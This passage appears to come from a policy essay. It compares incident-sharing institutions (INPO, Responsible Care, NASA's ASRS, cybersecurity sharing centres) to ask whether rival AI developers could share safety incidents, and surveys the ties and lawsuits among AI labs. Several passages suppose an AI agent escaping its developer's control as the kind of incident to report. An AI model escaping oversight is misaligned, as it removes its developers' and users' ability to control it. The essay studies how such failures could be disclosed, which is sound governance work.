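Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was the hardest test of these arrangements. INPO had criticised the plant for years and taken its concerns to senior management, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter that blamed the company's leadership as well as the operators. The company's chairman and president both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

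Peer pressure alone therefore failed at a plant that badly needed it. The executives could tolerate their peers' disapproval as long as the reactors were earning money. Once the NRC had stopped the reactors, the company's directors found INPO's criticism much harder to ignore. The shutdown order could not replace INPO, which had years of evidence about how the company's managers behaved and the standing to say that they should go.

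INPO has also been willing to go to the regulator, so a member that ignored it risked being reported. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

### Whether the plants became safer

INPO's published figures are impressive. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible annual output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels.

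INPO compiled these figures itself, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused. Every company that runs a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and a plant that runs without interruption makes more money.

A fall in everyday accidents also doesn't prove that a disaster has become less likely. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling notes that BP reported a fall of about 75 per cent in injuries and spills over a decade. During that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. BP had paid much more attention to slips and sprains than to the rare failures that destroy a plant. For reactors, emergency shutdowns are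 a better indicator than minor injuries because each one means that something went wrong with the equipment, but they still measure common problems.

INPO has also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. David Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so INPO should correct a plant before it falls below the NRC's. He counts Davis-Besse, D. C. Cook in Michigan and Palo Verde in Arizona as failures of INPO's enforcement.

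That argument shows that INPO sometimes fails, but not how often. Judging that would require knowing how many plants INPO put right before the NRC noticed anything, and the confidentiality that helps members speak freely keeps this from the public. INPO's response to Davis-Besse is easier to see. The industry had no body to follow up on such an event in 1977, but this time INPO sent every plant an account of it with recommendations, and INPO says its teams then reviewed how each station had carried them out.

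### Why candour was cheap for utilities

In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, at prices that state commissions set. An Ohio utility could explain a valve failure to one in Georgia without losing customers. In the earlier disclosure game, if separate territories reduce what a firm loses by reporting from 8 units to 1, the minimum chance of reciprocity or detection at which it will share falls from 44 per cent to about 1 per cent. Utilities in that position could share with very little trust, so INPO's success would be weaker evidence about firms that compete for the same buyers.

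Competition has since reached parts of the industry, which partly tests whether sharing depends on monopoly. According to INPO, utilities that now compete in some areas still agree that they need to share operating information, though they withhold cost and power-marketing data. If that is right, sharing did not need the monopolies to continue, though it may have needed them to begin, since the utilities had worked together for many years before competition arrived.

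AI developers are more direct rivals than even competing power companies. Power companies all sell the same electricity, and a plant that learns from another how to avoid a shutdown takes no particular customer from it. But a bank that hears about an escaped agent can switch to another developer's model, and an account of the escape might reveal something about how the agent's developer trains and tests its systems. INPO's method therefore probably carries over best where developers can describe a failure and its repair without revealing how they built the model, much as utilities keep their prices private. Where the two are hard to separate, sharing openly will put a developer at a greater disadvantage than it put a utility.

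### Responsible Care

In December 1984 poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies were already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

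The Chemical Manufacturers Association traced its origins to 1872, and its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Chemical companies also buy a great deal from one another. By Putnam's standards, the industry had plenty of social capital. Yet the association's members took nearly five years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, in October 1989, while the nuclear utilities had needed nine months. Some of the outreach to communities near plants started sooner.

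Every member of the association had to sign up to Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes governed firms' practices rather than their results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target for the amount. King and Lenox point out that a company might have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

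Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside checked it. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was cautious partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

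This could still have worked. Slow firms had to face faster ones at meetings, as nuclear executives did. The codes might have changed managers' ideas of what was normal, and a company could learn cheaper ways to cut waste. But the programme also gave careless firms a reason to join. After an accident, a company with a bad record could point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders who could not see inside the company could not tell it apart from other members.

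### Emissions of members and non-members

King and Lenox could test which effect was stronger because federal law had required factories to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the participants owned about a third of the facilities.

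King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each chemical released by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is worse than a pound of alcohol. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry could be expected to emit that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size, and a lower score than the year before counted as an improvement.

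In 1990 the members were dirtier than similar non-members. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They then improved more slowly than non-members, by a margin of about a ninth of the usual year-to-year variation in scores. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members.

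The evidence that membership made firms worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test has little power, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The emissions data can't show whether members became better at preventing accidents. Still, the data give no sign that Responsible Care helped its members cut pollution. Barnett and King cite other studies with similar results, including one of an environmental programme for ski resorts.

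The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, eventually changed the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to Lenox's criticism by saying it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The trade journalist Nick Basta reports that it also came to require outside audits of the management system. Barnett and King add that the association reportedly began to discipline some lax members, partly because of published findings that the programme had not reduced pollution. The new rules came after the years that King and Lenox studied, so their result doesn't show whether audits worked. It seems to have taken outsiders with reliable figures to get the audits introduced, and they had those figures only because the law required companies to publish them.

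### What members gained from Responsible Care

Members kept paying for the programme, which is odd if it did not make them cleaner. Barnett and King looked for the benefit in share prices. They collected 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. They then measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations, 735 firms in all, moved over the next five days compared with what the overall market would predict.

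Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share value. This loss rose to about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then fell to almost nothing. It fell because accidents at member firms did less damage to other companies. Members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents, so non-members got the same benefit without joining.

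These are small movements in noisy data, and the models explain only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in share prices. Investors might also have stopped worrying as time passed after Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for that and found no sign of it, but a test based on one disaster and one programme can't rule out much.

They suspect that the programme worked through communication. Member firms opened their plants to visitors and explained their precautions, and the association spent millions on advertising. An investor who already knew roughly what went on in such a plant would learn less from an accident there. This communication may be honest, but it shows that companies could protect their reputation by changing public opinion as well as by improving their plants. A shared reputation can therefore bring competitors together without making anybody safer.

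INPO's members faced the same temptation, and part of its design guards against it. INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public, the press or legislators because it holds that doing so would damage its objectivity. The chemical association was founded to defend against harmful regulation and still did so while it ran Responsible Care. A joint safety institution for AI that also lobbied for its members would be closer to the chemical model, and a fall in public alarm after it opened would be poor evidence that it was working.

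### How much of the difference is due to sanctions

King and Lenox conclude that industry self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and gain nothing from judging it wrongly. The nuclear industry had such outsiders in the NRC and the insurer, while Responsible Care had none until much later. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt the view that trust must come first, because the chemical industry had the longer history of association but built the weaker body.

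But the two industries differed in many other ways. The nuclear industry had far fewer operators, all of them joined, and they ran similar reactors, so an engineer from one plant could quickly see what was wrong at another. Chemical companies made thousands of different products and competed more. INPO inspected and graded plants, while Responsible Care asked firms to describe their own efforts. Any of these might explain some of the difference in results, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. Nobody measured how far the firms trusted one another before the disasters, and companies may belong to the same trade association for decades without trusting one another.

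The oil commission similarly found that offshore drillers would not reduce their risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not reduce those risks as far as possible. Oil & Gas Journal liked the idea of a self-policing body but doubted that much of INPO's model would fit, because the drilling industry is more fragmented and its companies use more varied methods, worry about exposing proprietary information and face greater antitrust risk. AI developers are few, like the utilities, but they also have secrets to protect from one another, as the drillers do.

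Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several companies founded to build new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join INPO. Only one of nine in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, so they have no operating plant that an insurer could refuse to cover or a regulator could close, and they have not seen what INPO did for the older fleet.

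Their hesitation is what we would expect if sanctions and self-interest hold INPO together, although the newcomers also lack the older firms' ties and some have a different attitude to safety. The hesitation may not last, since Oklo, another company in the pilot programme, hoped to join the suppliers' scheme within the year, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning to inspect power plants less often, which its chair justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Peach Bottom suggests that this culture is strong partly because of the inspections.

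## Aviation and cybersecurity: confidential reporting through a third party

INPO's members let one another's engineers into their plants, whereas pilots and computer security teams more often tell a neutral intermediary what went wrong. If such reporting works among people who have no particular confidence in one another, it is hard to defend premise 4, that nothing can replace trust in the sharing of incidents. Its defenders could still say that rivals must trust the intermediary instead of one another.

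### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying through cloud towards Dulles Airport near Washington. Its crew descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain 46 kilometres from the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. Investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and confusion over air traffic controllers' terms.

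A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had recently begun inviting anonymous safety reports from its crews, and these pilots reported that the chart was ambiguous. The airline warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. But as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains, the industry had no accepted way to circulate such a warning quickly, and the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

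United had not kept the near miss secret, and it had little reason to, because a federal board still controlled U.S. air fares and routes in 1974. If the two airlines had trusted each other more, someone at United might have phoned TWA, but pilots at every other airline would still have been using the same chart. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, nobody was responsible for passing the warning on.

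### Why the reports went to NASA

The FAA announced its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to punish people for what they reported. Pilots had good reason to hesitate, since the same agency could fine them or suspend their licences. It also employed the air traffic controllers. In August the FAA agreed to hand the programme to NASA, which knew a great deal about flying and had no power over anyone's licence. The FAA would pay for it and grant the immunity, and NASA would set the policy and run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

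A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with a detachable strip for the sender's name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the sender about anything unclear. NASA then stamps the strip and sends it back, so the sender has proof of filing and NASA keeps no record of the name. The analysts also remove details that could identify the people or the airline. The report goes into a database that anyone can search, and some reports appear in a monthly bulletin called *Callback*. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, though it can't order them to act.

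SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2024) describes the immunity as conditional and as a way to learn of lapses that might otherwise stay unknown. The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person sent the report within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows someone is unqualified to fly, and it does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

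This changes the sender's calculation. Suppose a pilot has strayed from his assigned altitude, he would lose 60 units from a suspension, and the FAA has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out by itself. If he keeps quiet, his expected loss is 3 units. If he confesses to the FAA without immunity, he loses 60. If he reports to NASA, he loses only the time it takes to write the report, and he removes the expected loss of 3. In the disclosure game for two firms, a sender always lost something and could recover it only if the other firm later sent reports in return. This pilot gains by filing even if no other pilot ever does, so he doesn't need to trust other pilots or airlines.

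He does need some confidence in NASA. If he would also lose 60 units by being exposed, filing is worthwhile only while he thinks the chance of exposure is below one in twenty. By 1996 NASA could point to more than 338,000 reports without one breach of confidentiality. The first reporters had no such record, but they had NASA's reputation and an advisory committee from across the industry. The committee had helped to design the programme, and the FAA counts it as a major factor in the programme's success. The first reporters also had Bill Reynard, a lawyer and commercial pilot whom NASA called "The Only Lawyer They Really Trusted" in the heading of its tribute to him. Reynard worked out much of the legal framework and then directed the system until 1996.

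### What the reports achieved

Billings, a NASA scientist who helped to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter. NASA produced 130 alerts from these reports. It had replies to 108 of the alerts, and in 70 cases somebody was taking action. A pilot who filed a report in 1976 could therefore see fairly soon that reports led to fixes. The number of reports per year rose from about 3,000 in the early days to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

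More reports don't necessarily mean more danger or more candour, because air traffic grew and more pilots learned about the immunity. Most reports also come from pilots, who sent 2,452 of the 2,568 that arrived in March 1996. Controllers sent 83, and everyone else, including cabin crew and mechanics, sent 33. The immunity may explain part of this, since a flight attendant has much less to fear from the FAA than a pilot does. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can work out from the total how often a given mistake happens.

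NASA has no doubt that the system saved lives. It probably did, given that its alerts covered hazards such as a faulty autopilot gyroscope on a 747 and a confusing taxiway sign in Louisiana, but nobody can compare American aviation with and without it. The evidence that people will report is much stronger. Reports kept increasing even as American airlines began to compete freely on fares and routes after 1978.

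AI developers would find it harder than airlines to stay anonymous. A report about a Boeing 737 at Chicago reveals little about which airline was involved once the name is removed, because several airlines fly that aircraft there. If one of six AI developers reports an escaped agent, each of the others can rule itself out, leaving five candidates, and the technical details may point to one of them. An intermediary could wait until it had several similar reports and publish them together, but another accident could happen in the meantime. TWA Flight 514 crashed only six weeks after the near miss. The intermediary might do better to send members a test that finds the flaw, without describing the incident.

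### Pooled flight data

The NASA system depends on people choosing to report incidents. Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have also run a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which uses data from the recorders that airliners already carry. The recorders capture events such as steep descents and terrain warnings whether or not the pilot reports them, so ASIAS can reveal some near misses that would otherwise stay hidden.

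Such data could embarrass an airline, for example by showing that its crews often land too fast. The airlines therefore give it to MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the American government. An airline can compare its figures with the whole industry's, but it can't see another airline's. FAA officials see combined results without airline names, and the agreements bar them from using the data to punish anyone. A board drawn from the FAA and the industry decides what MITRE may study.

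The findings go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions have worked together since the late 1990s. Its members study accidents and hazards, estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove and what it would cost, and agree on which to adopt. The team aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents in American commercial aviation by 80 per cent in ten years, and afterwards reported that the risk of death had fallen by 83 per cent.

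ASIAS explains almost none of that fall, because it started near the end of the ten years. The team's contribution is hard to separate from other causes. Hassan Shahidi, the president of the Flight Safety Foundation, names terrain warning equipment as a key contributor to the decline in fatal accidents. The team promoted that equipment, but the FAA also made it compulsory. Flying became safer in many other countries over the same period, and fatal accidents are so rare that a few more or fewer can change the rate a great deal. The team seems to have helped choose sensible remedies and get them adopted sooner, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the improvement.

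Pooled data is also useful only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In records the FAA already had, investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport. The earlier failure at Dulles came from the lack of a reporting channel. By 2025 such channels had existed for decades, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route, although it had the power to do so.

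### Sector bodies in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison for AI developers than aviation is, because companies, rather than individual pilots, share the reports, and an attack can embarrass a company in front of its customers. In 1998 a directive from President Clinton encouraged each critical industry, such as banking or electricity, to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). The banks opened theirs the following year. Its staff collect reports of attacks from members, remove the sender's name on request, and warn the other members.

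The banks' centre has several membership tiers, and the higher ones include more services. Dues depend mainly on a firm's size. Members also form smaller groups for particular kinds of business or threat, so a specialist can ask thirty people she knows a question without sharing it with several thousand firms.

Much of the sharing follows the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender gives each message a colour. A red message is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients of an amber message may pass it to colleagues and clients who need it, a green one can go to the wider security community, and anyone may publish a clear one. The colours are not legally binding, but a member that ignores them risks its reputation and its place in the group, which gives senders some assurance. A leak may be hard to trace, though, so the sender of a red message still needs some trust in its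 recipients.

Despite these precautions, few companies in the 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite reported their incidents to such a body. Companies said they feared lawsuits, competition law and public disclosure, and Congress tried to remove those fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies that share threat information under the Act, with the government or with one another, are protected from antitrust claims and other liability. The information is also exempt from disclosure laws. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must remove personal details first.

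### The government's automated exchange

To carry out the Act, the Department of Homeland Security opened a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, and can then submit "indicators", such as the address of a malicious website. The department's cybersecurity agency passes these to all the other participants within moments, without revealing the source. In theory this is close to ideal for people who don't trust one another, since it combines legal protection, anonymity and a public body as intermediary.

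The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that only 2 of 188 participants submitted cyber threat indicators in 2017 and 9 of 252 in 2018, while the rest only received them (*DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2020). Later figures are in the inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

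| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The large totals depended on very few senders. The number of indicators collapsed in 2022 after one federal body that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the body left over unspecified security concerns. The number recovered in 2024 because one private company joined and provided 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants. Without that company, the collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, hardly more than the year before.

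The auditors' interviews suggest why so few firms contributed. Of 17 participants interviewed for the 2020 report, 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. A bank cannot tell from an internet address alone whether the attacker is targeting banks or whether the address is still dangerous. The auditors concluded that the exchange needed more contributors to improve its information, but firms had little reason to contribute while the information was poor. Some participants had incompatible file formats, and others wanted training. Nobody ran the exchange full time, and its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. The Indian villages Krishna studied had a similar problem when they lacked people who could turn goodwill into results.

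The rules of the exchange also encouraged the kind of free-riding that Gordon and colleagues modelled, because a participant received the same feed whether or not it contributed. Anonymity reduced the risk to senders, but it also kept other firms from returning the favour or learning whose information was reliable. NASA avoids much of this difficulty because its analysts know who the sender is long enough to ask questions, and because the FAA, rather than other pilots, rewards the sender.

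### Whether law or trust holds firms back

The 2015 Act's protections against lawsuits were clearly not enough to make firms contribute. If fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle, the Act should have produced many more contributors. The same protections applied throughout the years in the table, so they can't explain why participation rose until 2020 and then fell by 65 per cent. They may still have been necessary, because some contributors might not have shared without them.

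Congress has since tested that unintentionally by letting the Act lapse twice. Its protections lapsed for six weeks after it expired on 30 September 2025, and for three days around the start of February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). As of late November 2026, the Act was due to expire again on 11 December. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, was refusing a long renewal unless it also barred officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

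Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the law, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would make sense if established members have working relationships that survive a gap in the law, while newcomers depend on assurances from their lawyers.

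This is one informed person's impression, though, and the lapses were a weak test. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. The February 2026 renewal applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so a firm that shared during that gap took less risk than it seemed to at the time. A permanent repeal might have a much larger effect.

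Others put more weight on the law. A coalition of 35 business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" of the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said uncertainty about liability is a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update, for instance to include attempts to copy a model by training another one on its answers. The business groups benefit from protection from lawsuits whether or not it leads them to share more, so the amount they share is better evidence of the law's importance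 to sharing than their requests to Congress.

Some evidence also suggests that trust matters. The agency's officials told the auditors that some federal bodies would share only with other federal bodies, and that others had policies that limited sharing to their own sector, but the exchange had no separate groups for those sectors. Fear of private lawsuits can hardly explain this, since these were government bodies. However, the officials also mentioned a lack of staff, and some bodies believed they had nothing useful to offer. The views of companies that left are mostly unknown, because only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached for the 2025 report replied.

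### Conditions for a working channel

The NASA system and the automated exchange both offered confidentiality and legal protection, but reports to NASA grew tenfold within about twenty years, while the exchange lost most of its participants after four. The comparison is rough because a pilot describing a frightening landing is very different from a server passing on addresses. Still, it suggests that protection from punishment works best when people get it by reporting. Filing a report gives pilots a defence they would otherwise lack, whereas the exchange only protected companies from risks created by contributing to it.

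People also need to see that someone uses their reports. Within months of opening its reporting program, NASA could show which alerts had led to action, and it sent readers lessons they could apply on their next flight. Participants in the cybersecurity exchange often could not tell whether an indicator called for any action. An AI intermediary that only collected incidents would probably have the same problem, even if every developer considered it honest.

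Specialists who deal with one another repeatedly can supply some of what a formal channel leaves out. They know whom to ask for background and can judge whether a warning is serious. This helps explain why the sector centres keep smaller groups and why sharing in Daniel's alliance seems to have changed little when the law lapsed. It is the best evidence in these industries for the view that trust must come first. But such groups can form inside an institution after it opens, as they did in the banks' centre.

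Senders must expect the recipient of their reports to keep its word. By the definition used here, that expectation is partly trust and partly assurance, because NASA's programme depends on a flow of reports that one leak could end. In 1976 the expectation rested on NASA's reputation and its lack of power over pilots' licences, and the airlines did not have to trust one another first. Premise 4 is therefore false for reports by individual pilots. The case is less clear for companies, because a developer could lose customers who learn that its agent escaped, and nobody can waive that loss as the FAA can waive a pilot's suspension.

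## What ties and quarrels exist among AI developers

Premise 5 is that AI developers don't trust one another enough. As the disclosure game showed, how much trust is enough depends on how much a report hurts its sender, and we don't know that for AI developers. We can more easily find out who has worked with whom, who is suing whom, and what people at these companies have signed.

### Former colleagues

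Many of the people who run rival AI companies used to work together. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps about 60 leading figures and 40 organisations, linked by jobs, research collaborations and investments. It calls the network "small and dense" and puts OpenAI at its centre. OpenAI hired many of its early researchers from the research group Google Brain. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and others left OpenAI together and started Anthropic around the beginning of 2021.

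These ties could help a joint safety institution. People who have built a model together know which of their former colleagues are careful and which can keep a secret, so they can judge better than a stranger whether someone who receives a warning will share one in return. The network also has some of the closure that Coleman saw among diamond merchants, so a researcher who leaked a rival's confidential report would probably meet the people he had let down and might one day want a job from them.

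But some of these people parted on bad terms. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable future systems, left in May 2024, said publicly that the company's safety culture had fallen behind its product work, and joined Anthropic. Someone who leaves like that may still fully trust his former teammates while having little trust in their employer. Fletcher and Khan find that safety-minded researchers have tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures. As a result, there are now friends on both sides, but the two companies' staffs may also agree less than they once did.

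Other people have left OpenAI for competitors and later returned. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and all three went back in January 2026. Kyle Kosic left to help found Elon Musk's xAI and returned a year later. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI regarded them as traitors, or perhaps their skills were so scarce that OpenAI took them back anyway.

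### What the career data measure

Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track the movements of 20,900 technical staff at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to three rivals: 25 per cent to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

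Movement of engineers between developers can be very one-sided. Fortune (2025), citing figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. A friendship can survive a move in either direction, but knowledge of how a company handles its failures mostly goes with the person who leaves. Anthropic must have many employees who have worked at its rivals, while the rivals have far fewer who have worked at Anthropic.

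*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were among the five most central firms in the American network in 2022, and all four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, directly or through a subsidiary. However, the firms that exchanged workers with a highly connected company tended to have few links with one another, so the market as a whole has less closure than Fletcher and Khan's map. Their map may look dense partly because they chose the leaders of a few closely related companies.

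The Li series also ends before most of the present rivalry began. It covers moves within the United States, within Europe and within Southeast Asia, so it doesn't show whether anyone moves between American and Chinese developers. More recent counts based on news reports are unreliable. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51 moves between leading AI companies since January 2025, while Keenable's *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* lists 19 for about the same period.

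Papers written jointly by two companies would be better evidence of cooperation than job moves, because people choose their co-authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports surprisingly little co-authorship between five large AI companies and six leading American universities, but that comparison leaves out papers the companies wrote with each other. Researchers from rival companies still meet at conferences, as von Hippel's steel engineers did, though they may have less freedom to talk. Nolan cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Studies that could expose weaknesses in its products, which a safety body would want to see, had reportedly become harder to publish.

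None of these sources measures trust adequately. They count jobs and papers, and a researcher may change jobs because of a friendship, a quarrel or a large pay offer. A better survey would ask staff at each developer whether they expect each named rival to keep their warnings confidential and to share its own. It would need to question engineers, executives and lawyers separately, and repeat the questions after a leak or a lawsuit. A record of the warnings each company had sent and received would be better still, because it would show what people did.

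### Hiring raids and lawsuits

Rivals also gain these shared acquaintances by hiring one another's staff. OpenAI lost at least seven researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025, according to Business Insider's *12 executives, researchers, others who left OpenAI in 2025*. In June 2026, DeepMind lost two researchers within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for its protein research, went to Anthropic.

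Poaching gives a company a practical reason to keep its staff away from competitors. If its best safety engineer explains a difficult failure to five rivals every month, all five learn how good she is. Her conversations could also cause legal trouble. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from prospective recruits. An intermediary whose own staff handled the reports would reduce both risks, since the engineers would not need to meet so often.

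The best-known dispute between AI developers, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is personal as well as legal. Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, but later sued, claiming that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and others had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a moneymaking business. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He also sued Microsoft for allegedly helping. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and PBS reports that Musk vowed to appeal. Because the claims were dismissed for missing a deadline, the case did not settle whether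 OpenAI had betrayed his trust.

A lawyer at OpenAI would have good reason to object to sending Musk's company a frank account of an accident, whatever the two companies' engineers thought of each other. Even a truthful report sent in good faith could be used as evidence in the next lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum already has an information-sharing agreement, and this quarrel doesn't directly divide its members because Musk's company isn't one of them, although Microsoft and OpenAI both are.

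### The Illinois bills

OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both members, backed rival bills in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would protect a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had a public safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. An Anthropic official called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes the split as part of an "ongoing feud" between the companies, whose chief executives had criticised each other in public and in private. Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

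Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would require safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The two companies' bills might affect disclosure in different ways. SB 3261 would compel some reports, while OpenAI's bill might make some companies less afraid of being sued over what they had written down. But OpenAI's bill would protect companies whether or not they had warned anybody, so it would not reward them for giving warnings. The government's cybersecurity exchange also gave firms no reward for contributing.

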